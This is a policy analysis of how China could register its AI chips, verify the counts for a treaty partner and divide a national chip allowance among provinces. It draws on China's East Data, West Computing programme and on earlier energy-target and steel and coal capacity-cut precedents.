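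Gao did not say what the 70 percent is a share of. If it is a share of the official total, and AI chips are covered at the same rate as other computing, about 660,000 H100-equivalents were not covered in June. If there are also chips that no survey has found, real coverage is below 70 percent.

The roadmap also limits the kinds of allowance Beijing could use. Officials need only a good list, which is Gao's first stage, to assign each holder a number of chips, but they would need the third stage to share out computing time across the whole country. If a treaty took effect in the next few years, Beijing would have to allocate chips rather than computing time, except on machines the state already runs.

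### What the register misses

The 2025 plan covers "public" computing power without defining the term. It probably means capacity for rent, since the plan aims to connect leading companies' public resources, which implies that they also have non-public ones. If so, a cluster that ByteDance or DeepSeek uses only to train its own models needs no code. The census and the January order cover more, but it isn't public which companies the order treats as "key" or what they must do. Automatic reporting may therefore be weakest for the training clusters that would worry a treaty partner most.

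The ministry's 2024 survey also missed small sites, because it covered only centres with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts, or 250 kilowatts in all. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so a centre just under the threshold could hold about 190 of them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a site hold only 16 without monitoring.

**Smuggled chips.** Juniewicz's low and high estimates of China's smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than half the official national total for June 2026. Many of these chips may already be in that total, but some owners have reasons to leave theirs out. A company that declares B200s admits to holding chips that American rules bar it from buying, and it could lose its other American suppliers if that leaked. A state-funded data centre might want to hide foreign chips from Beijing because such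 centres are required to use domestic ones.

A treaty partner would have a different problem with smuggled chips. Nvidia's sales records would end with a buyer in, say, Malaysia, so the partner would count too many chips there and too few in China. If the treaty froze each country's stock, counting the smuggled chips would raise China's cap and reward the smuggling, but leaving them out would lead their owners to keep them hidden. An amnesty for chips declared before the baseline date is probably better, because inspectors can monitor declared chips.

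**Military sites.** Civilian agencies ran the surveys, and the published notices went to companies and civilian officials, so the register probably does not include the armed forces' computing power. Beijing could set aside part of the allowance for them without publishing details, but a treaty partner would then have to accept a number it could not check.

**Idle local centres.** CAICT found that use varies widely between AI data centres, especially those that local governments or state-owned companies built (中国信通院's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, 2025). The register can make these centres look busier than they are. Xiamen's specification defines a centre's overall use rate as the share of its capacity that customers have rented, so a centre that rents out half its chips counts as 50 percent used even if the tenants run nothing. A city could protect its allowance by renting chips to a company it owns.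 Officials could catch this by checking the hourly readings.

### What a treaty partner would need

Even a complete register would only record what owners had told Chinese officials. Xiamen's system encrypts and signs each return, which shows who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but the signature does not prove that the chips exist or that the owner has no others. Beijing might also have edited the data, and a foreign government would have no way to tell. It might not see the register at all, since Shanghai's census notice forbids disclosing the data to any organisation or individual.

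Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. They check whether a country's declaration is correct (the declared material is there) and complete (there is no other material). In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation. The International Atomic Energy Agency took its own samples, and their composition pointed to several operations, which North Korea's own records could not have shown.

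For chips, the equivalent work starts at the factory. Inspectors would calculate the stock they expect to find:

expected stock = last count + chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped

Inspectors would then compare the expected number of chips with the number they find. Each term in the calculation needs its own evidence, such as factory output, customs records and the witnessed destruction of old chips. China's register starts at the data centre, so it provides little information about chips in a warehouse. The chip IDs in Xiamen's sample data look like database keys, which inspectors could not match to a factory's serial numbers.

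If large clusters had to move into monitored sites, as Scher and colleagues propose, any large cluster found elsewhere would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge its owner's explanation. The move would be very disruptive for China, where cities and companies have spread their chips over many sites.

Electricity use could help find undeclared sites. China's computing facilities used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about 1.6 percent of national consumption, according to *算力设施领域节能降碳工作不断推进* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese electronics newspaper. That is an average of about 19 gigawatts. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts before cooling, or 0.7 percent of that average, which is too small to notice in the national figure. But a single site drawing 130 megawatts needs a large substation and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph.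 An operator could split the chips among ordinary data centres to hide them, which would make them much harder to spot, but the slower connections between sites would make them worse at training large models.

### How to catch a false register

Inspectors could first compare growth in the register with the supply of chips. The official total rose from 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 to 1,590 at the end of the year, an increase of about 810,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output for the whole of 2025 at 530,000. Officials had just finished a census and were connecting the first provinces, so the increase probably includes many chips that already existed. Smuggled chips may explain some of the rest. A treaty partner should ask for an explanation before accepting any Chinese total as a baseline, though the gap is not evidence of fraud.

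Beijing could use the 2025 census to catch owners who inflate their holdings. Companies filed those returns with no reason to think an allowance would depend on them. Officials could add each holder's documented purchases since then to its 2025 figure and question any baseline claim much higher than the total. The method gets weaker each year as the national stock grows, and that stock nearly tripled between June 2025 and June 2026.

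Electricity records can also be used to check how many chips a site has declared. Shanghai's 2026 notice on energy inspections covers computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, or about 2 megawatts, enough for some 1,500 H100s. A site that uses far more power than its declared chips could draw is probably hiding some, and a site that uses almost none may have declared chips it doesn't have. These are also Chinese government records, so a foreign partner would want its own meters.

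At declared sites, inspectors could check a random sample of racks instead of counting them all. If a fraction p of the racks does not match the declaration, the chance that a random sample of n racks misses every bad one is about (1 − p)^n. If 5 percent of racks are misdeclared, checking 60 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If 1 percent are, it takes about 300 checks to have the same chance. The inspectors would have to choose the racks themselves, at short notice, or the owner could correct those racks before the inspection.

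Finally, inspectors could compare a developer's registered chips with the models it releases. If chips run at a third of their rated speed, which is typical of large training runs, 1,000 H100s would take about four and a half months to train a model like DeepSeek-R1. A company that had registered only 1,000 H100s but released such a model every month would be getting computing power from somewhere else. It could say it had rented chips abroad, and inspectors would need the foreign cloud company's records to check.

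## Placing data centres: East Data, West Computing and the provinces

A register would show officials where the chips are. Since 2022 Beijing has tried to decide where new ones go, through the East Data, West Computing programme (东数西算). Provincial governments carry out much of the programme and can block, speed up or pay for a data centre at several points. They could probably use the same powers to influence how a national allowance was divided.

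### Hubs, clusters and zones

Demand for computing in China is highest on the crowded east coast, while the west has more land, cooler air and cheaper electricity. When the NDRC approved the western clusters, TechCentral reported that eastern data centres were also struggling to expand because local governments limited their electricity use. The East Data, West Computing programme started in February 2022. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes it as the successor to three national schemes that moved water, electricity and gas across the country.

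The NDRC named eight national hubs and ten clusters within them, the sites where large data centres should go. Three of the hubs are around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and a fourth covers Chengdu and Chongqing. The others are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, which are poorer or more thinly populated. Eastern cities were to keep work that cannot tolerate delay, such as guiding self-driving cars, while storage and model training moved west. Each hub set up a group to lead construction, and provincial leaders head the groups in Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia.

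The layout now has a third tier. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) calls the layout "8+10+3", where the three are zones in which officials plan computing and electricity together. Western wind and solar farms often produce more power than the grid can take, so operators switch some of them off, a practice called curtailment. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, finds that the largest data-centre clusters are in the regions where curtailment is highest. Ma reads the 2026–2030 energy plan as an attempt to use computing to absorb the surplus, partly through direct lines from wind and solar farms to data centres.

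Two other plans from the summer of 2026 have the same aim. According to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026), the NDRC and the National Energy Administration now require developers to plan new data centres together with renewable power projects. MLex's *China wants AI, power infrastructure planned together under new grid blueprint* (2026) reports that the two agencies' plan for the power system treats electricity and computing as one system. Dividing chips by population would conflict with these policies, because it would send most of the chips to provinces without spare electricity.

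### Targets and results

The target officials met most comfortably was to place at least 60 percent of new computing capacity in the hubs by the end of 2025. Five agencies set it in December 2023 (Xinhua, 2023). In August 2025 Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said the hubs had more than 60 percent of new capacity and 620 of the country's 780 EFLOPS of AI capacity (China Daily, 2025), or 79 percent. But the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where companies would have built anyway, so officials could have met the target without moving much capacity west.

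Results on energy efficiency were mixed. Power use effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, so a PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20 percent. The 2022 rules required a PUE below 1.25 in the east and below 1.2 in the west. At the end of 2025 the average for ultra-large facilities was 1.34, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That average includes older buildings, so new ones may well comply. The national target was an average below 1.5 for all data centres by the end of 2025, which required little improvement because the average was already 1.5 in 2021.

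The western clusters did worst on utilisation rate, which an official glossary defines as the share of a data centre's racks that are in use. The 2022 approvals called for a rate of at least 65 percent in the clusters, and the national target for the end of 2025 was 60 percent. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding that the rate was only 34 to 41 percent in Gui'an (Guizhou), Qingyang (Gansu) and Zhongwei (Ningxia) in 2025.

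These figures are less of a concern under a cap on chips, because an empty rack holds no chips and would use none of the national allowance. Low rack use mostly means wasted spending on buildings and grid connections. A planner dividing chips would need to know how many installed chips stand idle, which the rack figures do not show.

### How a data centre gets permission

Large data centre projects in China now need national approval before construction can begin, according to the research firm BloombergNEF, cited in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). In 2024 the NDRC and other agencies issued an action plan for greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, which directs new large projects to the hub clusters first. It also bars them, in principle, from any city whose data centres have been open for a year and are less than half full overall. By 2025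 the NDRC also wanted to see a signed agreement with a buyer of the computing power and a minimum rate of use, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, though the report's source did not give the thresholds.

The energy review comes next, and a province can reject a project at this stage. Officials examine how much electricity the project will use, how efficiently, and how much of it will be renewable. The 2024 plan encourages provinces to set stricter standards than the national ones, and to admit new projects only in exchange for closing inefficient old ones. It makes an exception for AI centres in the national layout, for which provinces have to speed up the review and guarantee the power supply. A province can therefore obstruct an ordinary private project much more easily than one that Beijing has chosen.

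Local governments also control land and water. Inner Mongolia bans data centres from cooling with groundwater, so operators in the city of Ulanqab use reclaimed water and, for nearly ten months a year, cold outside air. Under the region's siting policy, *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024), new data centres with 3,000 or more standard racks should in principle go to its Horinger cluster. The region enforces this through window guidance, meaning informal instructions to companies. The stated penalty for building elsewhere is the loss of official support.

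Electricity is the main thing a western province can offer data centres. Caixin Global's *How a windswept city in north China became an AI powerhouse* (2026) puts the price of power in Ulanqab at 0.30 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each 0.1 yuan off the price saves it 880 million yuan a year. Beijing has limited how far provincial governments can lower prices by decree. The 2024 plan requires them to withdraw the electricity discounts they created for energy-hungry industries, and proposes higher prices for inefficient data centres. But a province can still reserve land for wind farms and decide who gets the power. Inner Mongolia promises a quota of new wind and solar capacity to AI centres that cost at least 10 billion yuan and exceed 10 EFLOPS.

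Direct subsidies are small by comparison. Hohhot, the region's capital, spends 128 million yuan a year on computing and AI, including 50 million on compute vouchers, and has a separate industry fund of 3 billion yuan (廉 2026, in a Chinese newspaper). The 128 million yuan is about a seventh of what the tenth of a yuan on electricity is worth to a single large centre. Cities outside the hubs also offer subsidies. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, subsidises computing and electricity, and has used 1.085 billion yuan of a 2-billion-yuan fund, according to 张 and 徐 (2026).

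State investors often help pay for the buildings and the chips, and their funding comes with the rule that new centres use domestic chips. Central funds and very long-term treasury bonds pay for national data infrastructure, and the three state telecom operators own about a third of the country's data-centre capacity.

| Step | Who decides | What the province can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of large projects | NDRC | Lobby |
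| Energy review | Mostly the province | Refuse or delay, except for projects Beijing has chosen |
| Land and water | Province and city | Refuse |
| Electricity | Beijing sets pricing rules, the province plans supply | Steer cheap power to chosen companies |
| Subsidies | Province and city | Spend |
| Investment | State companies, local funds, private firms | Spend, but no longer on small projects |

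Under a cap, officials could add a chip allowance to this existing process by refusing national approval to any project that lacked the chips to fill it. This would weaken the provinces. Western provinces can bargain now because electricity and land are scarce in the east. If chips became the scarcest input, a province with cheap power but no allowance would have little to bargain with.

### Overbuilding

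In the 2021 plan for the hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, officials warned against a rush to build that would leave supply and demand out of balance, but the rush happened anyway. Reuters found 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in computing centres in 2024 procurement records, ten times the 2023 figure. In the first seven months of 2025 the state invested another 12.4 billion, most of it in Xinjiang, which is not one of the eight hubs. Four people in the industry estimated that data centres were running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity.

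Local officials had targets to meet and expected government bodies and state companies to become customers. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, that local governments raced to build data centres, often without regard to the local grid or actual demand.

Distance made it harder to find customers. Hanso reports that a private line carrying one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be three quarters of the total cost of a computing job. Data from Qingyang travels west to Lanzhou before going east. Many western centres ended up storing data instead of processing it, and analysts began to joke about "East Data, West Storage".

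Beijing tightened the rules in stages. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) called for closer justification of new projects where less than half the racks were in use. A year later the NDRC's plan banned such projects in principle. In 2025 the NDRC assessed the whole sector, examined projects planned after 20 March more closely, and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. Investors and officials cancelled more than 100 projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, calls for the "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure, which Schaefer interprets as Beijing taking back control over where capacity gets built.

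Beijing has not taken back all control over local plans. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, announced a 100-billion-yuan data and computing park. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, had just opened the first half of a 30-EFLOPS centre. Both places are in or near eastern hubs, so the projects may fit the national plan. But a town government that can announce an investment of that size is still setting its own goals.

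Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, find that China has high data-centre vacancy alongside a shortage of capacity for AI. They trace both to the industry's history of building for many small customers, whereas AI developers want large sites, which fill quickly. The idle space that worries the NDRC is therefore a poor guide to how many chips a cap would leave unused. Selling idle capacity between regions is a partial remedy, but only where there are chips to rent out.

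### Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and Qingyang

Inner Mongolia is the programme's clearest success. Its capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363 EFLOPS in August 2026, according to *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (闫, 2026). If almost all of that is AI capacity, as it is in Hohhot, the region has roughly 15 percent of China's AI capacity and under 2 percent of its population. Ulanqab, a city in the region, is about 350 kilometres from Beijing, and a signal takes less than five milliseconds to reach the capital. By the end of 2025 the city had attracted 84 projects worth more than 500 billion yuan. One of its development zones has 22 under construction.

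The city expects its computing industry to use 9 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2026, up from 4.3 billion in 2025. In the new industrial park, the government will have wind and solar farms built collectively and distribute the power to each data centre. City officials think the surrounding area could supply more than 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The park's managers will already be dividing one limited resource among companies, though they have not had to divide chips.

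Guizhou, in the south-west, started earlier but has less capacity. China Daily (2026) puts it at just over 150 EFLOPS in 2025, nearly three times the 2024 figure, with 50 data centres built or under construction. Investment in computing facilities that year exceeded 22 billion yuan. The province's target for 2026 is only 190 EFLOPS, an increase of about 27 percent, while national AI capacity grew by 63 percent in the first nine months of the year. Guizhou's share of national capacity will shrink unless it grows much faster than planned.

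The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) reports that spending on infrastructure and incentives for builders has left Guizhou with one of the highest debt burdens in China. The province's economy grew by an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, but its wages grew more slowly than in all but one other province. Data centres employ few people once they are built. If officials froze allowances at present shares, Guizhou would at least have an asset to set against its debt, so its government would have good reason to fight for a freeze.

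Qingyang, in Gansu province, doubled its capacity from 50 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 to 100 a year later, even though more than half its racks were empty in 2025. Hu and Ma (2026) report in *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* that 13 more data centres are under construction and nearly 390,000 racks are planned. The plans include a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips costing 36.6 billion yuan. Gansu expects to pass 150 EFLOPS in 2026.

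Some plans are too ambitious for a planner to use as a basis for allowances. Zhongwei, the Ningxia cluster, aims for 800 EFLOPS by 2027, which Hanso considers unfeasible. That would be more than a third of China's total in June 2026, and the region had 31 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. But Zhongwei also has one of the better remedies for overbuilding. It now rewards builders only after they have found customers and installed the equipment. A national planner could copy this by granting allowances only for installed chips that have a customer.

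### Whose computing power is it?

The western hubs exist mainly to serve users elsewhere. Inner Mongolia's 2024 measures aim to attract demand from Beijing, the Yangtze delta, Guangdong and the north-east. They refund 30 percent of what companies and universities spend on computing through the Horinger platform, up to 2 million yuan a year, and the published text does not limit the refund to local buyers. Alibaba Cloud runs nearly half of Ulanqab's data centres. DeepSeek and Z.AI are each building centres of a gigawatt or more in the north and north-west. Some users are local, such as Qingyang's city government, which runs its online services with DeepSeek's model, but such uses need a tiny fraction of 100 EFLOPS.

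One site in Ulanqab shows how complicated ownership can be. The Beijing data-centre company VNET announced the project with the city government and an investment company from Shandong province. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the site holds Huawei chips equal to 123,000 H100s and will hold 388,000 H100-equivalents in late 2027. Epoch AI thinks the chips may belong to ByteDance, also based in Beijing, but marks this as speculative. If Inner Mongolia's official capacity figure is at FP16 and includes this site, the site accounts for about a third of the region's capacity.

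Counting by location would give that third to Inner Mongolia. The region could then decide whether ByteDance kept its chips there, and charge it to do so. Every province would have a reason to attract as many chips as possible before the baseline date, which would revive the building race that the NDRC has spent three years trying to stop. Counting by user would give the chips to ByteDance, or to Beijing as its home city. ByteDance rents nearly all its data-centre space and occupies about a fifth of the country's total, so counting by user would shift a large part of the national total from the provinces that host its chips to ByteDance or Beijing.

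Existing policy leans a little toward counting computing power by user rather than by host. The 2024 plan encourages eastern and western regions to pair up and create "computing enclaves" (算力飞地), in which an eastern region presumably uses capacity that a western one hosts. It also calls for a better way to divide the benefits but doesn't propose one. For large rented clusters, counting by user seems more sensible, because the host province supplies power and land but has no say in what the chips compute. Provinces would then need allowances only for local users, and the west would earn its money from electricity and rent, as it mostly does now.

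Beijing might hesitate to write that rule down because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. A treaty partner could ask why chips in Ulanqab count toward their user when chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count toward Malaysia.

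## Dividing a national total among provinces: energy targets and capacity cuts

Officials in Beijing would have to give each province a number, however they count chips that companies rent across provincial borders. The NDRC has done this for energy since 2006, and central ministries began cutting steel, coal and aluminium capacity in 2016. The energy targets provide the best evidence of how provinces bargain over targets and what they do when they are about to miss one. The capacity cuts are closer to a cap on chips, because officials had to count equipment and get rid of some of it.

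### The energy arithmetic

Under energy dual control (能耗双控), Beijing sets each province a target for total energy use and another for energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output. The intensity targets came first. The five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 set a target of a 20 percent cut, and the next three plans set targets of 16, 15 and 13.5 percent, according to the Center for Global Sustainability (2026) at the University of Maryland. The last target equals a cut of about 2.9 percent a year.

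Energy use equals output multiplied by intensity. If a province's economy grows by 6 percent in a year and its intensity falls by 3 percent, the sum is:

1.06 × 0.97 ≈ 1.028

The intensity target allows energy use to rise by about 2.8 percent, or by 4.8 percent if the economy grows by 8 percent. The target alone therefore doesn't cap total energy use, since a province is allowed more energy if it grows faster.

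The target for total energy use is meant to limit consumption even when a province's economy grows quickly. Inner Mongolia's draft measures for 2021 set a 3 percent cut in energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP, and limited growth in total energy use to about 1.9 percent. The region would meet both targets exactly if its economy grew by about 5 percent. At 6 percent growth, it would have had to cut intensity by 3.9 percent to stay within the total. Officials would also deny an energy review to any energy-intensive project without a quota.

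A treaty cap on chips would work like the total, and a province could not earn more chips by growing.

### How provinces bargained

For the 2006–2010 plan, the NDRC asked each province to propose its own target for reducing energy intensity. *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China* (Kostka and Goron, 2020) reports that 15 provinces proposed the national figure of 20 percent, 12 proposed less and four proposed more. The NDRC accepted the higher proposals and pressed the 12 provinces with lower ones to raise them, which all except Tibet did. Of the 31 provinces, 20 ended up with a target of exactly 20 percent. *Target Allocation for China's Provinces* (Ohshita and Price, 2011) attributes these targets to "rapid assessment and negotiation".

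The table shows the percentage cuts in energy intensity for a few provinces, from the full list in Jin, Kuramochi and Asuka's *Energy and CO2 Intensity Reduction Policies in China* (2013).

| Province | Target, 2006–2010 | Reported result | Target, 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang | 20 | 20.01 | 18 |
| Guangdong | 16 | 16.42 | 18 |
| Jilin | 22 (first 30) | 22.04 | 16 |
| Inner Mongolia | 22 (first 25) | 22.62 | 15 |
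| Ningxia | 20 | 20.09 | 15 |
| Xinjiang | 20 | 8.91 | 10 |
| China | 20 | 19.1 | 16 |

Jilin had volunteered to cut its energy use per unit of output by 30 percent, and halfway through the plan it had to ask for a lower target. Provinces learned from this and lobbied hard before the next plan. Guangdong pointed out in a public letter that it already used only 60 percent as much energy per unit of output as the national average. Ningxia asked for a target of 2.1 percent and got 15. Central and western provinces argued that the east had grown rich on their cheap energy and labour and should now do more. Eastern provinces replied that cuts would cost less in the west, where factories wasted more energy.

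The NDRC set targets that varied by province, but mostly not by much. According to Dialogue Earth, it sorted the provinces into four rough groups by level of development. Five rich coastal provinces had a target of 18 percent, while Qinghai, Xinjiang, Tibet and Hainan had a target of 10 percent. Rich provinces had harder targets on paper, but 22 of the 31 provinces were within one percentage point of the national figure. Kostka and Goron think planners lacked the data to set better targets. One city official they interviewed could not check the energy use that factories reported. Nearly uniform targets require little data and make it hard for a province to claim that its neighbour got a special deal.

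If Beijing divided chips the same way, each province would probably keep close to its present share, adjusted slightly for its wealth, and provinces that overbuilt would benefit.

Provinces also disagreed about whose total should include the energy used to make goods consumed elsewhere. Shandong complained that half of the 14 million tonnes of fertiliser it made each year went to other provinces, and Inner Mongolia and others suggested counting energy toward the final consumer. The NDRC kept counting it toward the province where factories used it, which is a precedent for counting ByteDance's chips in Ulanqab as Inner Mongolia's.

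### Targets inside a province

Each level of government divides its target among the governments below it, and many add a safety margin. In the 2016–2020 plan, the city of Chenzhou in Hunan had to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 13 percent, but it gave two of its districts targets of 30 and 25 percent. If a province did the same with chips, it would hand out less than its allowance, and the rest would go unused unless another province could borrow it.

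Lower-level officials also protected themselves. They told Kostka and Goron that superiors gave the best performers higher targets the next time, which they called "whipping the fast and hard-working cattle". Some held back savings they could have made, to have something left for the next plan. If officials planned to take away idle chips, the owners would have a similar reason to keep them switched on.

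### Penalties for officials

Provincial leaders are personally accountable for the targets under the target responsibility system, and their superiors grade them every year. Under the "one-vote veto", a leader who misses an energy target loses awards and other honours even if the rest of the year's record is excellent, and repeated failure can hurt their chances of promotion. Beijing can also refuse to approve investment projects in a province that misses its target, or cut its infrastructure funding.

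In practice the central government has enforced the veto loosely. Xinjiang cut its energy intensity by 8.9 percent against a target of 20 percent, and the central government left the province out of the final evaluation. Hainan had met only 23 percent of its target in 2013 but was graded "complete" two years later, by which time the NDRC had stopped publishing the detailed results. Such exceptions do little harm while the targets are domestic, but a foreign government that had accepted a cap on its own chips would be unlikely to excuse a miss like Xinjiang's.

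### 2010: power cuts and rewritten baselines

Heavy spending on steel and cement after the financial crisis pushed energy intensity up in early 2010, the last year of the plan. Beijing ordered the provinces to catch up, and several did so by cutting off electricity. Jiangsu made electronics factories close for five days in every two weeks, according to *China Blackouts Factories, Villages To Meet Energy Targets*. Inside Climate News' *Chinese County Resorts to Blackouts in Pursuit of Energy Efficiency* (2010) reports rolling cuts of 22 hours in Anping county, Hebei. More than 1,000 people complained on a website that the *People's Daily* had set up. The State Council, China's cabinet, banned the practice, and in March 2011 the NDRC's chairman, Zhang Ping, publicly apologised.

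Every province except Xinjiang reported success, and nine finished within a tenth of a percentage point of their target. So many near-exact results are suspicious. *Biased data revisions* (Ma and Zheng, 2018) found one way provinces reached their targets. After the 2008 economic census, statisticians could revise old figures, and some provinces with energy targets to meet raised their reported energy use for 2005, the base year. A province that had really cut its intensity by 18 percent could report 20 percent by adding just 2.5 percent to its 2005 energy use, because 0.82 ÷ 1.025 = 0.80.

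Companies also falsified records. Jin and colleagues cite an audit of power, steel and cement companies in 20 provinces that found 121 steel companies had overstated their closures of old plant. These cases involved 23.5 million tonnes of ironmaking capacity.

The central government's best check on provincial figures was its own calculation of national energy use. The National Bureau of Statistics (2023) explains that it calculates this mainly from supply, while provinces calculate theirs from consumption, so the national figure is not the sum of the provincial ones. One study that Jin and colleagues cite put the gap between national and provincial carbon dioxide data at 1.4 billion tonnes. Comparing the register with the supply of chips would reveal a national gap in the same way, but officials would still have to find out which province was wrong, which energy statisticians have never fully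 managed to do.

The baseline is also the weak point in dividing up chips, so Beijing should reject later revisions to its 2025 census of computing power unless the chips' owner has purchase records.

### 2021: the warnings come too late

After 2010 the NDRC began to publish a "barometer" rating each province's progress as green, orange or red, to prevent another rush in the final months. In the first quarter of 2021 only 10 of 30 provinces met both targets, according to Reuters' *China warns two thirds of regions for missing energy targets* (2021). The NDRC's list for the first half of 2021 shows that energy intensity rose in nine provinces, including poor western ones such as Qinghai and Ningxia and two of the richest, Guangdong and Jiangsu.

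Factories had recovered from the pandemic faster than the rest of the economy. Argus' *China issues new warnings over provincial energy use* (2021) calculates that in Shaanxi and Qinghai electricity use grew more than 1.9 times as fast as output, against 1.28 times for China as a whole. The provinces then abruptly restricted production. Guangxi, Guangdong and Jiangsu told steel mills to produce no more in 2021 than in 2020, although steel output had already risen a lot by July, according to SMM's *Guangxi, Guangdong, and Jiangsu Announced Crude Steel Production Cut Plans for Aug-Dec* (2021). A mill that had run 10 percent above the previous year for seven months would have had to run 14 percent below it for the other five.

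Power cuts spread across much of the country that September. Many people blamed dual control, but coal was also short and expensive. S&P Global (2021) describes the energy curbs as making the coal shortage worse, which seems about right.

Under a cap on the chips each province holds, a province over its limit would have to sell or scrap some, because chips that were switched off would still count. Blackouts would be a risk mainly under a yearly limit on computing time, which a province could meet by switching machines off in December.

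### The exemptions

The NDRC had already decided to loosen the system. Its September 2021 plan, *完善能源消费强度和总量双控制度方案*, gives each province a basic intensity target that it must meet and a harder "incentive" target. A province that meets the harder target no longer has to meet its target for total energy use. The total excludes renewable electricity above a required minimum, as well as energy used by major projects that the Party leadership and the State Council have approved, if those projects start production within the plan period. The NDRC also holds back part of the national total for such projects. A province that runs short can buy quota from one with a surplus, as long as it meets its basic intensity target.

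For chips, Beijing could copy the energy system's reserve and quota sales, because neither raises the national total. Copying the exemptions would be much riskier. When the NDRC excuses a steelworks from Hebei's energy target, China simply uses more energy, but excusing a favoured data centre from a treaty cap would put China in breach unless another holder gave up the same number of chips. Provinces would certainly ask for such exemptions, since they have had them for energy for five years.

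### From energy to carbon

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, drops the binding target for energy intensity and prioritizes carbon intensity, which it aims to cut by 17 percent. It sets no absolute limit on emissions, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the plan points out. China missed its previous target of an 18 percent cut in carbon intensity, achieving about 12 percent, according to Enerdata's *China's 15th five-year plan aims to cut carbon intensity by 17%* (2026).

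In April 2026 the Party and the State Council issued stricter rules for grading provinces, *碳达峰碳中和综合评价考核办法*, which cover each province's Party committee as well as its government. Each province drafts its own five-year and annual targets, the NDRC checks them against the national goals, and the Party leadership approves them. The five main indicators are total carbon emissions, carbon intensity, coal use, oil use and the share of energy from non-fossil sources. A province that misses any of them fails for the year and has 30 working days to send Beijing a correction plan. The Party's Organization Department, which decides officials' careers, supervises the process.

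Seriously falsified data now means an automatic fail, and the NDRC can make spot checks or hire outside verifiers. In April 2024 Kang Yi, the head of the statistics bureau, admitted to the national legislature that some local governments were still faking statistics and that the penalties were too light. The legislature then raised the maximum fine for companies in serious cases from 200,000 to 500,000 yuan. The threat to officials' careers is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines, though it also gave them their reason to fake the data.

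Computing already falls under these carbon rules. According to *State Council unveils carbon peak pathway* (Hou, 2026), the government wants new computing facilities to run mainly on non-fossil energy. A province that powered data centres with coal would use up its own room for emissions, so western provinces with plenty of wind and sun would have an advantage in hosting chips even if Beijing gave every province the same allowance.

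### Steel and coal

In early 2016 the State Council decided to cut steel capacity by 100 to 150 million tonnes over five years. China had more than 300 million tonnes of surplus capacity, according to Mizuho Bank's summary of the decision. Each province filed a plan with the State Council listing its furnaces, and signed a responsibility letter committing it to cut a set tonnage. So did the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which manages the largest state companies for the central government. A mill owned by the central government therefore counted toward SASAC's total rather than its province's.

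Beijing could use the same arrangement for chips. The three state telecom operators answer to SASAC, so Beijing could give their data centres an allowance without any province having a say. The 2026 carbon rules also require SASAC to write its own grading system for central companies.

For the first year, the NDRC planned to cut 45 million tonnes of steel capacity and 280 million tonnes of coal capacity, according to Steel Technology's *China to cut steel capacity by 45 million tonnes this year* (2016). The government reported cuts of 65 and 290 million tonnes. It had also expected to move 880,000 workers out of the two industries but moved 700,000, according to SteelOrbis' *State Council* (2017). Steel output rose slightly despite the cuts, because local governments could meet their targets by closing furnaces that were already idle.

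Provinces could do the same with chips by scrapping old or broken ones and keeping the best. If officials wanted a real reduction, they would need to count only chips that had been working before the cut. The hourly readings that Xiamen collects could show which chips those were.

Beijing also told coal mines to plan for 276 working days a year instead of 330, which cut their permitted output by 16 percent. Coal prices rose sharply. In September the NDRC began letting mines produce more, and by November it had allowed all legal mines to return to 330 days for the winter. The Development Research Center of the State Council (2016), a government think tank, warned that month that rising prices were making it harder to cut capacity. A limit on working days is easy to impose and easy to lift, since the equipment is still there. A treaty partner should therefore trust a cut in the number of chips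 more than a promise to run them less.

The central government set up a compensation fund of 100 billion yuan, mainly to pay for moving workers to other jobs. Data centres have few workers, so a similar fund for chips would go to the owners, and mostly to large companies. Compensation for a deep cut would be expensive. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, 100 billion yuan would buy fewer than half a million, under a fifth of China's official stock in September 2026.

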